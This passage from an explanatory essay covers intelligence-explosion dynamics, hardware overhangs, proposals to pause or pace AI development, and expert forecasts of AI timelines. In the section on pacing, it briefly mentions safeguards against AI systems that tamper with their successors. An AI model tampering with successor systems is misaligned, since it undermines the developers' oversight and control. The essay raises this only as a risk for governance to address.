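His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If the steps that take nine-tenths of a process's time become instant and the rest don't change, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Estimates of r come from decades in which researchers, chips and data all grew together, so they can't show what happens when one of these stops growing.

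Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as computing power. As in chess, exponential growth in computing has brought roughly linear improvement in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. By the usual chess figures, thirty doublings of effective computing, a billionfold increase, would add 900 to 1,800 rating points. That would turn a club player into a world champion or better, but it is a far less dramatic change than the increase in computing. A very sharp rise in software efficiency might therefore produce a more gradual rise in what AI can do.

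Thorstad is also unconvinced by Chalmers's defence of the proportionality thesis. Chalmers observed that a modest difference between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that it compares skill at design rather than intelligence, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to do what Turing did.

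Forethought's estimates are closer than Chalmers's example to the evidence Thorstad asks for. But they describe the past few decades, and the Singularity requires the growth to continue until AI is far beyond any human. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that it will.

### The strength of the feedback in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the loop is already strong enough. They ask when AI progress would accelerate by itself, with no growth in human researchers or computing power, and derive this condition:

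(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capabilities from better algorithms) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. They use 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. They measure capabilities as the exponential of the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. On that measure the third term is about 6.5, so the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

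Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on this, so they make a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, whereas 15 per cent a point would have produced a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger.

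The result is sensitive to the first term. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still grow threefold, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point. The fourfold figure would already exceed that threshold. But research inputs have probably grown faster lately too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. These numbers are too uncertain to say with confidence whether present systems are above or below the threshold.

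An acceleration could also be narrow, with AI getting very good at work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, but improving more slowly at work where results are slow or hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues expect this uneven help to produce spurts of growth that end when an unimproved part of the process holds back the rest. For example, a program that already uses its chips at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double its efficiency.

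### Byrnes's case for a late and sudden transition

Steven Byrnes thinks that measurements of this kind concern the wrong sort of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that large language models will never be able to start a company and build it into a billion-dollar business without human help, however much developers add to them. He expects human-level AI to need a new learning algorithm, similar to the brain's. As evidence that one exists, he cites the human cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning system that can learn farming, science or rocketry without being redesigned.

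His scenario is an extreme version of Shulman and Sandberg's software-limited case. He had already thought it likely that a gaming computer could run such an AI, and he now guesses that one gaming graphics processor could also train it from scratch. He expects that by the time somebody finds the algorithm, the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies. The hardware overhang would apply to training as well as running the AI, so developers wouldn't need a large cluster for either.

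He also expects very little work between the first impressive results and an AI that outperforms people at almost everything, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, which he says has millions of person-years of research in the same interval. Ten people could do 30 person-years of work in three years, so the transition would be sharp even if AI never improved itself. A hundred copies of a human-level AI could do the same work in about four months. He thinks AI that outperforms people at almost everything is probably 5 to 25 years away, though he isn't very confident.

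Byrnes argues that such a valuable algorithm could have gone undiscovered until now, because a solution can be simple and still very hard to find. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare where large profits are at stake. But he points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, had gone unsolved despite a million-dollar prize.

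Byrnes's scenario depends on language models stalling, which he asserts without argument. The Epoch index has risen 16 points since early 2025 and shows no sign of a stall, although one could still come. If language models reach human level first, they will probably do much of the research that finds any better algorithm, and the transition will have begun before that algorithm arrives. The estimate of 30 person-years is the least well supported part of the scenario. Byrnes infers it mainly from the idea that intelligence has a simple core, but a simple algorithm can still take a lot of engineering before it works well, as neural networks did.

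### Slowing development on purpose

A pause in AI research creates a hardware overhang if chip production continues. If clusters kept growing 2.5-fold a year during a five-year pause, they would be about 100 times as powerful by the end. Developers could then run about 100 times as many copies of a given system, or train a much larger one straight away.

The factor of 100 is probably too high, because most of the new chips are for AI. If companies couldn't develop better systems, their revenue would grow more slowly and investors would have less reason to pay for new data centres. If spending stayed flat, hardware would improve only as fast as performance per dollar, which at 49 per cent a year is a factor of about 7 over five years. Cunningham and colleagues expect even minor obstacles to releasing AI models to slow the growth of both revenue and computing power. They also cite a report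 that American developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition, which is already having some effect on supply.

Limiting chips instead would avoid the overhang, but it would work less well if AI can already do most AI research. Forethought calculates that at that stage, even with no new hardware and with r below 1, software progress alone could keep AI improving at about today's overall pace for a year or so. Most proposals for regulating AI would track chips or limit training compute, and fast software progress would quickly make those limits outdated.

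Forethought suggests pacing software progress directly. AI companies would measure how fast their software improves and report it to trusted outsiders. They would also commit not to let AI speed up progress beyond some threshold, such as five times the recent rate, without strong security, safeguards against AI systems that tamper with their successors, and outside approval for major decisions. This would let improvement continue while companies put the precautions in place, so it should create a smaller overhang than a complete halt. But companies would have to trust one another's measurements, and software progress is hard to measure even for the company making it.

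Forethought also describes a less deliberate kind of pacing, in which governments might restrict AI when progress seemed alarming and relax the rules when it seemed slow, much as they tightened and loosened lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. Progress could then stay close to exponential for some time, even if the underlying feedback would otherwise have made it accelerate sharply or peter out.

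Byrnes would prefer AI to arrive later, because research on making it safe is far from finished, but he doubts that existing campaigns for delay will help. The campaigns focus on language models, while the researchers he worries about most are trying to replace language models and can present their work as the safer alternative. These researchers experiment with small models and publish the results freely, which governments would find very hard to stop. Once an algorithm that could replace language models was public, tens of thousands of groups could use it to train a powerful AI, so monitoring the largest data centres would achieve little. In this scenario, a pause on large training runs could even backfire if it moved talented people into the search for such an algorithm while leaving the existing chips in place.

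Sandberg drew nearly the opposite lesson from the overhang. If a late breakthrough is more dangerous, one response is to remove the software obstacles now, so that human-level AI arrives while hardware is still scarce. He admitted this would be very hard, since anyone who knew how to do it would probably have done it already. He also considered slowing Moore's law, but wondered who would want to. The argument for hurrying is weaker now that a single training cluster can run hundreds of thousands of copies of a model, because hardware may not be scarce even if human-level AI arrives early. Hurrying also gives up time that safety researchers could use.

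Sandberg also suggested speeding up whole brain emulation, which he expected to be limited by hardware. Emulations might be easier to make safe than AI designed from scratch, and they might reveal how cognition works early enough to avoid a large overhang. But he recognised that slow progress in neuroscience could delay the project while computers kept improving, in which case there would still be an overhang when the first emulation arrived.

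## When a delay could mean that no Singularity comes

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came after 2030. But he also described how it might never come, rather than just come later, if people had underestimated the brain.

### Ten orders of magnitude short

In August 1992 the computer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge reports that the participants generally agreed that a mind could run on something other than a brain, but disagreed about how much hardware it would take. A minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, in which case the largest computers might fall short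 of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

With a doubling every 18 months, hardware grows by ten orders of magnitude in about 50 years, so this shortfall should only have moved parity to the 2040s. Vinge thought it might mean that parity never came. His reasoning was roughly:

1. Chips get harder to design as they get more powerful.
2. Eventually the work becomes too complex for people, and hardware keeps improving only if machines take over the design.
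3. If the brain is ten orders of magnitude ahead, machines will not be capable enough by then.
4. Hardware levels off far below the brain, so nobody ever builds the machines that could have designed better chips.

The usual calculation of a delay assumes that hardware improves independently of progress in AI. In Vinge's version, each depends on the other, so the size of the error matters much more. Hardware can make up for an error of a factor of a thousand before the designers get stuck, which delays the Singularity by 15 years, but it can't make up for a factor of ten billion in time, so no Singularity comes.

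He expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s if this was right. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see the period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

Vinge was more optimistic in his answer to Penrose, who thought neurons exploit quantum effects. According to *Excerpts from The Spike*, from Damien Broderick's book about the Singularity, Vinge replied that engineers could master any physical trick neurons use, perhaps after extra decades of research. The two positions are compatible only if hardware keeps improving through those decades.

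### What hardware did instead

Processors' clock speeds did stop rising around 2005, almost on Vinge's schedule. But the cause was heat, not the difficulty of design, and manufacturers kept raising performance by putting more processors on each chip.

The fastest computer in June 1993, built by Thinking Machines, ran at about 6 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Matching a brain ten orders of magnitude more powerful would take 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, close to Dettmers's estimate of 10^21. The Colossus 2 data centre now has a peak of about 1.5 × 10^21. Roughly seven of the ten orders of magnitude gained since 1993 came from faster processors and three from using more of them. The comparison overstates the modern machine's capacity, because its peak figure is for less precise arithmetic and a brain simulation would reach only part of it. Still, the shortfall that worried Vinge has more or less closed, and the hardware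 argument could now hold even if the pessimists at the workshop were right about neurons.

This didn't require an intelligent machine. Engineers used ordinary design software, which places and connects billions of transistors, and the industry hired far more researchers to make up for their falling productivity. Vinge had mentioned that computer-aided design spares people drudgery, but he underestimated how far such tools could go. He may only have been too early with his second step, though. An industry can't keep doubling its research staff forever, so at some point it will need machines to do more of the thinking or accept slower growth.

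### Software that never works

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes a failure that begins with software. Nobody works out how to program a mind, and large projects that try to exploit faster computers fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers then stop wanting better hardware, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier is in sight. Materials research also stagnates, partly because it lacks new computers. Data storage keeps improving longest because its structure is simple and regular, so people have wonderful entertainment and enormous databases that no program can use properly. Vinge called these years the Age of Failed Dreams and imagined elderly nerds in retirement homes in 2040 asking where the Singularity was.

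Shulman and Sandberg's hardware overhang depends on chips improving while software lags. In Vinge's scenario, chips also stop improving if the lag lasts long enough. A software breakthrough after that would have much less spare computing power to use, and researchers would have worse tools to look for it.

So far there is no sign of the loop from disappointing software to weaker demand. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose about fifteenfold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, and AI systems now write a good deal of software. But the loop could still start later, as Benjamin Todd describes in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026. AI might automate every computer-based task with answers that are easy to check, but remain poor at long, ill-defined work. Revenue would then stop growing, free models would catch up with the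 best commercial ones, and companies would struggle to pay for the next round of research. Todd doesn't think this is the most likely outcome, but a plateau in AI progress would be enough to cause it.

Vinge sketched three futures for a world without a Singularity:

- In *A Return to MADness*, nuclear powers threaten each other with mutual destruction again, under environmental stress. He considered this a very plausible way for civilisation to end.
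- In *The Golden Age*, population declines peacefully, everyone becomes prosperous, and people have thousands of years to make use of what they know.
- In *The Wheel of Time*, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. Vinge feared that this was much more plausible than the golden age, and admitted that almost nobody knows how deep the collapses would be or how long recovery would take.

Only extinction or a collapse without recovery rules out a Singularity for good. Survivors of a lesser collapse could try again. Even in the golden age scenario, Vinge thought it reasonable that humanity would become something greater after 20,000 or 50,000 years. He still regarded the Singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic future and kept to his original window of 2005 to 2030 (Vinge, 2010).

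### An argument that allows for centuries

Chalmers states the case for an intelligence explosion in a form that can absorb a much longer delay:

1. Human-level AI will come before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once it exists, AI+ (AI beyond the most intelligent human) will come soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ (AI far beyond any human) will come soon after, absent defeaters.

He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. It may arise from circumstances, such as a disaster or a lack of resources, or from motivation, such as disinclination or active prevention.

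In a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci criticized the argument. He took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way, which would make the conclusion close to empty. Chalmers guards against this reading in his paper. If intelligence can't go much beyond the human level, or if each improvement makes the next one harder, the argument is false, and Chalmers can't excuse it by calling the obstacle a defeater.

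Hanson agreed that civilisation should have vastly greater mental capacities within centuries, but objected that this followed simply from extrapolating history. Allowing centuries makes Chalmers's conclusion much safer than Kurzweil's, but also less distinctive.

Chalmers's premise that human-level AI will come could still hold after a delay of decades, but a delay of a thousand years would exceed his time limit. If he dropped the limit, the premise would be compatible with any finite delay. He argues that people will eventually be able to emulate a brain, and that engineers should be able to produce faster whatever evolution produced without foresight. Neither argument depends on when hardware reaches parity with the brain, but both fail if computing power levels off permanently below what AI needs, as in Vinge's case. Chalmers counts a shortage of resources as a possible defeater. However,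 he concedes that the line between being unable to use a capacity and never having had it is blurry, and a civilisation that can no longer improve its chips is close to that line.

The steps from human-level AI to AI+ and AI++ are conditional, so a late arrival of human-level AI doesn't contradict them, but it can weaken the claim that they follow soon. Chalmers expects AI+ within decades of human-level AI partly because computer technology keeps advancing, and he expects the later steps to be quick because AI+ would run on much faster hardware than a brain. If human-level AI arrives late because hardware has almost stopped improving, the first reason no longer holds, and perhaps the second doesn't either.

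The method that succeeds also matters, because Chalmers's second premise requires an "extendible" method, one that developers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, but brain emulation may not, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. If brain emulation is the only method that works, human-level AI could arrive without leading directly to AI+. Chalmers thinks emulations would still help people find an extendible method, for example by doing research on faster hardware.

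A delay also gives defeaters more time to occur, and an argument that allows centuries for AI to arrive has to account for this. If, for illustration, a permanent defeater has a 0.2 per cent chance of occurring each year, the chance that it occurs is about 10 per cent over 50 years and 63 per cent over 500.

Chalmers considers motivation the most likely obstacle, while Vinge thought that competition would defeat any ban. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues in Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that people underestimate moral change. Between 1880 and 1920, he says, intellectuals generally assumed that people would redesign future generations once they knew how. Scientists now have the means, but almost none want to use them, so nobody has to inspect every laboratory.

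Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society decided to lift it. He thinks a long moratorium could come to seem normal and discourage investors, though it could also provoke a backlash or let computing power build up. A slower path to human-level AI would give norms against building superintelligence more time to form. But the comparison with human cloning is imperfect, because AI offers much larger profits and military advantages. Chalmers also doubts that prevention could last indefinitely.

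### Why slower growth lowers the later odds

If nobody knows how much computation human-level AI needs, slower growth in computation changes how likely it is to arrive in any particular year. People often picture a slowdown as only moving the date back by some number of years.

Suppose that human-level AI needs more training compute than anyone has yet used, and that the missing amount is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude then has a 10 per cent chance of containing the threshold:

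chance of arrival in a year = orders of magnitude gained that year / 10

Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, which is a gain of 0.7 orders of magnitude and gives a 7 per cent chance each year. If it grew by a factor of only 1.4 a year, the gain would be 0.15 orders of magnitude and the annual chance would be 1.5 per cent.

Suppose growth runs at the fast rate for five years and then drops to the slow one. The first five years cover 3.5 orders of magnitude, with a 35 per cent chance of success. If AI hasn't arrived by then, the threshold must lie in the remaining 6.5. With continued fast growth, the chance of reaching it in the sixth year would be 0.7/6.5, or about 11 per cent. With the slowdown, it is 0.15/6.5, or about 2 per cent.

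| Cumulative chance of arrival | Fast growth throughout | Fast for five years, then slow |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 50% | 7 years | 15 years |
| 75% | 11 years | 32 years |
| 100% | 14 years | 48 years |

The slowdown adds nothing to the first row and 34 years to the last, whereas a fixed postponement would add the same number of years to every row. Someone who expects growth to slow in five years should therefore keep the same probability for the next five years and spread the remaining probability over a much longer period.

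A delay alone makes the Singularity only slightly less likely ever to happen. With a 0.2 per cent annual risk of a permanent defeater, the chance that one comes first rises from about 1.4 to 3.5 per cent. A ceiling on computing growth matters far more. If slow growth lasted 20 years and then stopped for good, computing would have covered 6.5 of the ten orders of magnitude, leaving a 35 per cent chance that human-level AI never arrived by this route.

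Spreading the probability evenly over ten orders of magnitude is an assumption. A forecaster who thinks present systems are close to human level should put more of the probability in the first few orders of magnitude, which makes the early years matter even more.

### The case for a decisive few years

Todd applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. 80,000 Hours reports that the computing power available for AI is growing about threefold a year, and Todd expects this to continue until at least 2028. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, already uses around half of its most advanced production capacity for AI chips. Once that share doubles, supply could grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories.

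Those factories depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Todd thinks that even at full capacity, ASML might allow chip production to grow by only 20 per cent a year from 2029. With chips becoming 30 per cent more efficient each year, computing power would grow about 1.5-fold a year. Progress that used to take two years would take three to five.

The supply of researchers is limited too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the field can't repeat such growth many times before it runs out of talented people. If growth in both chips and researchers slowed dramatically, progress that would have taken two years might take five to seven.

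Todd therefore expects one of two outcomes, probably between 2028 and 2032. Either AI will earn enough to pay for its next round of training and do enough research to make up for the shortage of researchers, or progress will slow and the yearly chance of AGI will fall substantially. The AI Futures Project also projects that computing power will gradually grow more slowly.

Barring a major pause, Todd very roughly gives 40 per cent to transformative AI in the next few years, 30 per cent to a later arrival before 2036, and 30 per cent to everything else. If the first period ends with 2029, the chance averages about 12 per cent a year until then and 5 per cent a year from 2030 to 2035. The second figure is lower partly because AI may already have arrived by then. If we count only the cases where it hasn't yet arrived, the yearly chance falls only from about 15 to 11 per cent. On these numbers,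 the steep drop would come after 2035. Todd warns that his estimates can move by 25 percentage points from day to day, so they can't show exactly when the odds fall.

Ord also expects the growth in inputs to slow, but he is less confident that AI will get far enough first. In February 2026, in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he predicted that growth would slow appreciably from 2027. He argued in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies* that computation for reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched the amount used for initial training on text, and that companies could then afford roughly another tenfold increase. After that, it would have to grow at the pace of computing as a whole. He has told 80,000 Hours that, on one measure, halving an AI model's remaining error takes a million times as much computation. At fivefold annual growth, each halving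 would take more than eight years.

Ord also expected a slight slowdown in 2026, but the results Todd reports show little sign of it. In 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, but AI had essentially mastered it by September. Ord would answer that rapid progress was most likely in mathematics, because a computer can check the answer and the model can try again. An AI learning to run a profitable café this way might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. He adds that nobody knows whether AI has one more layer of ability to master or ten, which is the same uncertainty as the ten orders of magnitude in the example.

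### What could keep the odds from falling

Better algorithms could make up for slower hardware. According to Todd, the computation needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, a gain of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Adding this to the example raises the yearly chance to 12 per cent before the slowdown and 6.5 per cent after it, a much gentler fall. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so slower growth in computing should slow this progress too. If algorithmic progress fell to a third of its present pace, the yearly chance after the slowdown would be about 3 per cent.

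A new paradigm might help more, since it could cross several orders of magnitude at once. Todd observes that a new driver of progress has appeared every year or two, and a more fundamental advance, such as deep learning, every ten years or so. In 2024, when gains from larger models seemed to be running out, training models to reason became the new driver. If one fundamental advance came each decade and each had a 10 per cent chance of being enough, that alone would add a chance of about 1 per cent a year, however slowly chips improved. But this record comes from a period when money and researchers were pouring into the field, and Todd expects new drivers to keep appearing only as long as that continues. Ord thinks that a failure of scaling by the early or mid-2030s could mean that AGI needs conceptual breakthroughs, which present AI systems haven't shown they can produce.

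AI that designs chips is the most direct answer to Vinge. In the argument about speed that Chalmers traces to Solomonoff, human-level AI designs the chips. A forecast in which human-level AI has not yet arrived can't rely on that, so weaker systems would have to do the design work instead. They might manage it, as ordinary design software did before them.

But design isn't the main bottleneck Todd describes. If AI doubled the annual gain in chip efficiency from 30 to 60 per cent while production still grew by 20 per cent, total computing power would grow 1.9-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold. In the example, that raises the yearly chance from 1.9 to 2.8 per cent, still well short of 7. To restore the recent pace, companies would also need many more factories, lithography machines and power stations.

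Todd thinks that enough money might provide the extra chip factories and electricity. TSMC has spent only $150 billion on factories and equipment in five years, and AI companies could pay two or three times as much for electricity because it is a small part of their costs. Investment on that scale would probably require AI revenue in the trillions of dollars, compared with about $100 billion a year now. Revenue is least likely to grow that much if AI has stopped improving, which is when the extra factories would be needed most.

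## What forecasters have said about timing

In 1965 I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He had no trend in chip performance to extrapolate, since Gordon Moore first described his law that same year. Forecasters based most of the famous later dates on such trends, and have only recently stopped relying on them.

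### Dates drawn from hardware

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) based his forecast of 2005 to 2030 on the steady improvement of hardware. He named calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years.

In a 1998 paper, Bostrom made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, based largely on his estimates of when computer hardware would match the human brain. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Technological singularity*, Kurzweil thought superhuman AI would appear around the time the world's computers together outmatched all human brains.

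In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec describes how his forecast changed. In 1974 he thought that a million linked microprocessors could match the brain in about ten years, given a few billion dollars and an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of the decade he thought a supercomputer could do so in twenty years, if people tried as hard as the weapons laboratories did. Nobody made either effort. In the mid-1980s he turned to cheap machines and predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach 10^13 operations a second by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the requirement to 10^14 and lowered the price to $1,000, but kept the date at about 2030.

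The later goal requires a hundred times as much computing per dollar. With a doubling every two years, that should have delayed his date by 13 years, but computing prices had begun to fall faster, which offset the whole delay and left his date unchanged. The date's stability is therefore no evidence that he had measured the brain correctly.

Good's date has passed without such a machine. Kurzweil's 2029 and the ends of Vinge's and Bostrom's windows all fall between 2029 and 2033.

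### Studies of past predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The predictions varied widely, but the most common was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', which would suggest that knowing about AI doesn't help people predict when it will arrive.

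Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this last conclusion to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had misread a column about how each forecaster arrived at a date, and their published data did not separate experts from non-experts. The comparison is therefore not evidence about expertise, but the finding that the predictions disagree widely doesn't depend on it.

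Another problem with the sample is that people who expect AI soon have more reason to announce it. Donald Michie's 1970s survey of computer scientists covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980. Most respondents seem to have thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala apparently counted the whole survey as one prediction. The joke that experts have always put AI twenty years away may describe the people who made public predictions better than the field as a whole.

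Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference and Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models were better than expert judgement. The hardware argument therefore deserves some credit even where its dates are wrong, because critics can identify the faulty premise.

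### Forecasts in late 2026

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the answers date from December 2024, although AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. About 10 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited replied.

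The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at forecasting. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's latest dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from volunteers. The AI Futures Project published new dates on 10 November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that the intelligence explosion would probably come in 2027 "after all". Scott Alexander gives his own dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

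AI companies mostly state targets or possibilities, not median forecasts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a probability for an AI that builds its own successor without human involvement.

| Source | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Method | 50 per cent date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
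| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Survey of 1,580 researchers | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | Same survey | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Expert panel | 2050, if before 2100 (superforecasters: 2047) |
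| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a conversation test and a video game | About 1,800 volunteers | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | About 1,900 volunteers | October 2032 |
| Scott Alexander | 2026 | AI is intelligent enough for 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs | Personal judgement | 2034 |
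| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI | Several models, plus judgement | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI |
| Jack Clark (Anthropic) | May 2026 | AI builds its successor without people | Personal judgement | During 2028 (30 per cent by 2027, about 60 by the end of 2028) |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Company target | March 2028 (not a median) |

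### How much comes from definitions and conditions

The first two rows come from the same survey and are 56 years apart. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every occupation too. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in wording may explain part of it. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey and 69 in 2023, so the answers are converging, but they are still too far apart to treat either as the researchers' settled view.

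AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes merging the two questions and reporting a range. Applied to the 2023 answers, this method gives a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This 55-year range represents the answers much better than a single median does.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert on its panel considered 80 per cent likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80 per cent, or about 40 per cent. By 2065, the conditional figure reaches 75 per cent, which makes the unconditional chance 60 per cent. The unconditional median would therefore fall around 2057. These figures are approximate because the medians of two separate questions don't combine exactly.

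Panelists were asked when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so a system could qualify some time before the panel accepted it. *Introducing LEAP* had earlier summarized the answers to a similarly worded question as the average expert giving a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that panelists had been asked what share of the panel would choose that description at the end of 2030. A panelist could be almost certain of moderate progress and still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

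The institute asks only about non-physical work and allows a higher cost, whereas AI Impacts asks about every task. The institute's definition should therefore be easier to meet, yet its date is eight years later. The difference must come from who answered, how the question presented the choice, or both.

The AI Futures Project's date is for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which covers one job in one kind of company. For AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is closer to the other definitions, its members give a probability of between 35 and 65 per cent before 2028. They expect this so soon after the first event because they think automated researchers will speed up the remaining progress. A panelist who doubts this effect could accept the date for the researcher and still expect general automation decades later.

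Some forecasts also leave out major delays caused by policy. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI much, and AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that science continues undisrupted. Someone who expects a long pause would therefore predict a later date, even if they agreed with the forecasters about the technology.

Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap is under three years and a 50 per cent chance that it is under ten. An engineer forecasting when AI could do the jobs and an economist forecasting when it does them could therefore give dates ten years apart even if they agree on how AI will develop and spread.

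### Movement since 2023

The researchers' median for machines that can do every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to about 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. The largest jump came in the year after ChatGPT's release, when AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) drew answers from 2,778 researchers. The latest date is close to the result of an older survey, from 2012 and 2013, which Müller and Bostrom (2025) report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The median expert then expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2050. That survey had different respondents, so the comparison is loose.

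Metaculus forecasts have moved much less. The median for "general" AI fell steeply before the middle of 2023 and has stayed close to the early 2030s since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel began only in 2025, so it has no earlier AGI date to compare. But it did repeat a question about AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within a point of their first answer.

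OpenAI wrote in 2023 that superintelligence could arrive this decade. Its target for 2028 is more specific than that, but not clearly earlier.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts the most, first to later dates and then to earlier ones. Its members had come to expect later dates than those in *AI 2027*, and in August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timeline, gave a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. By November all the members expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

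Their main reason was a report that METR published on 5 November. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI was progressing there roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI itself was helping. They measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

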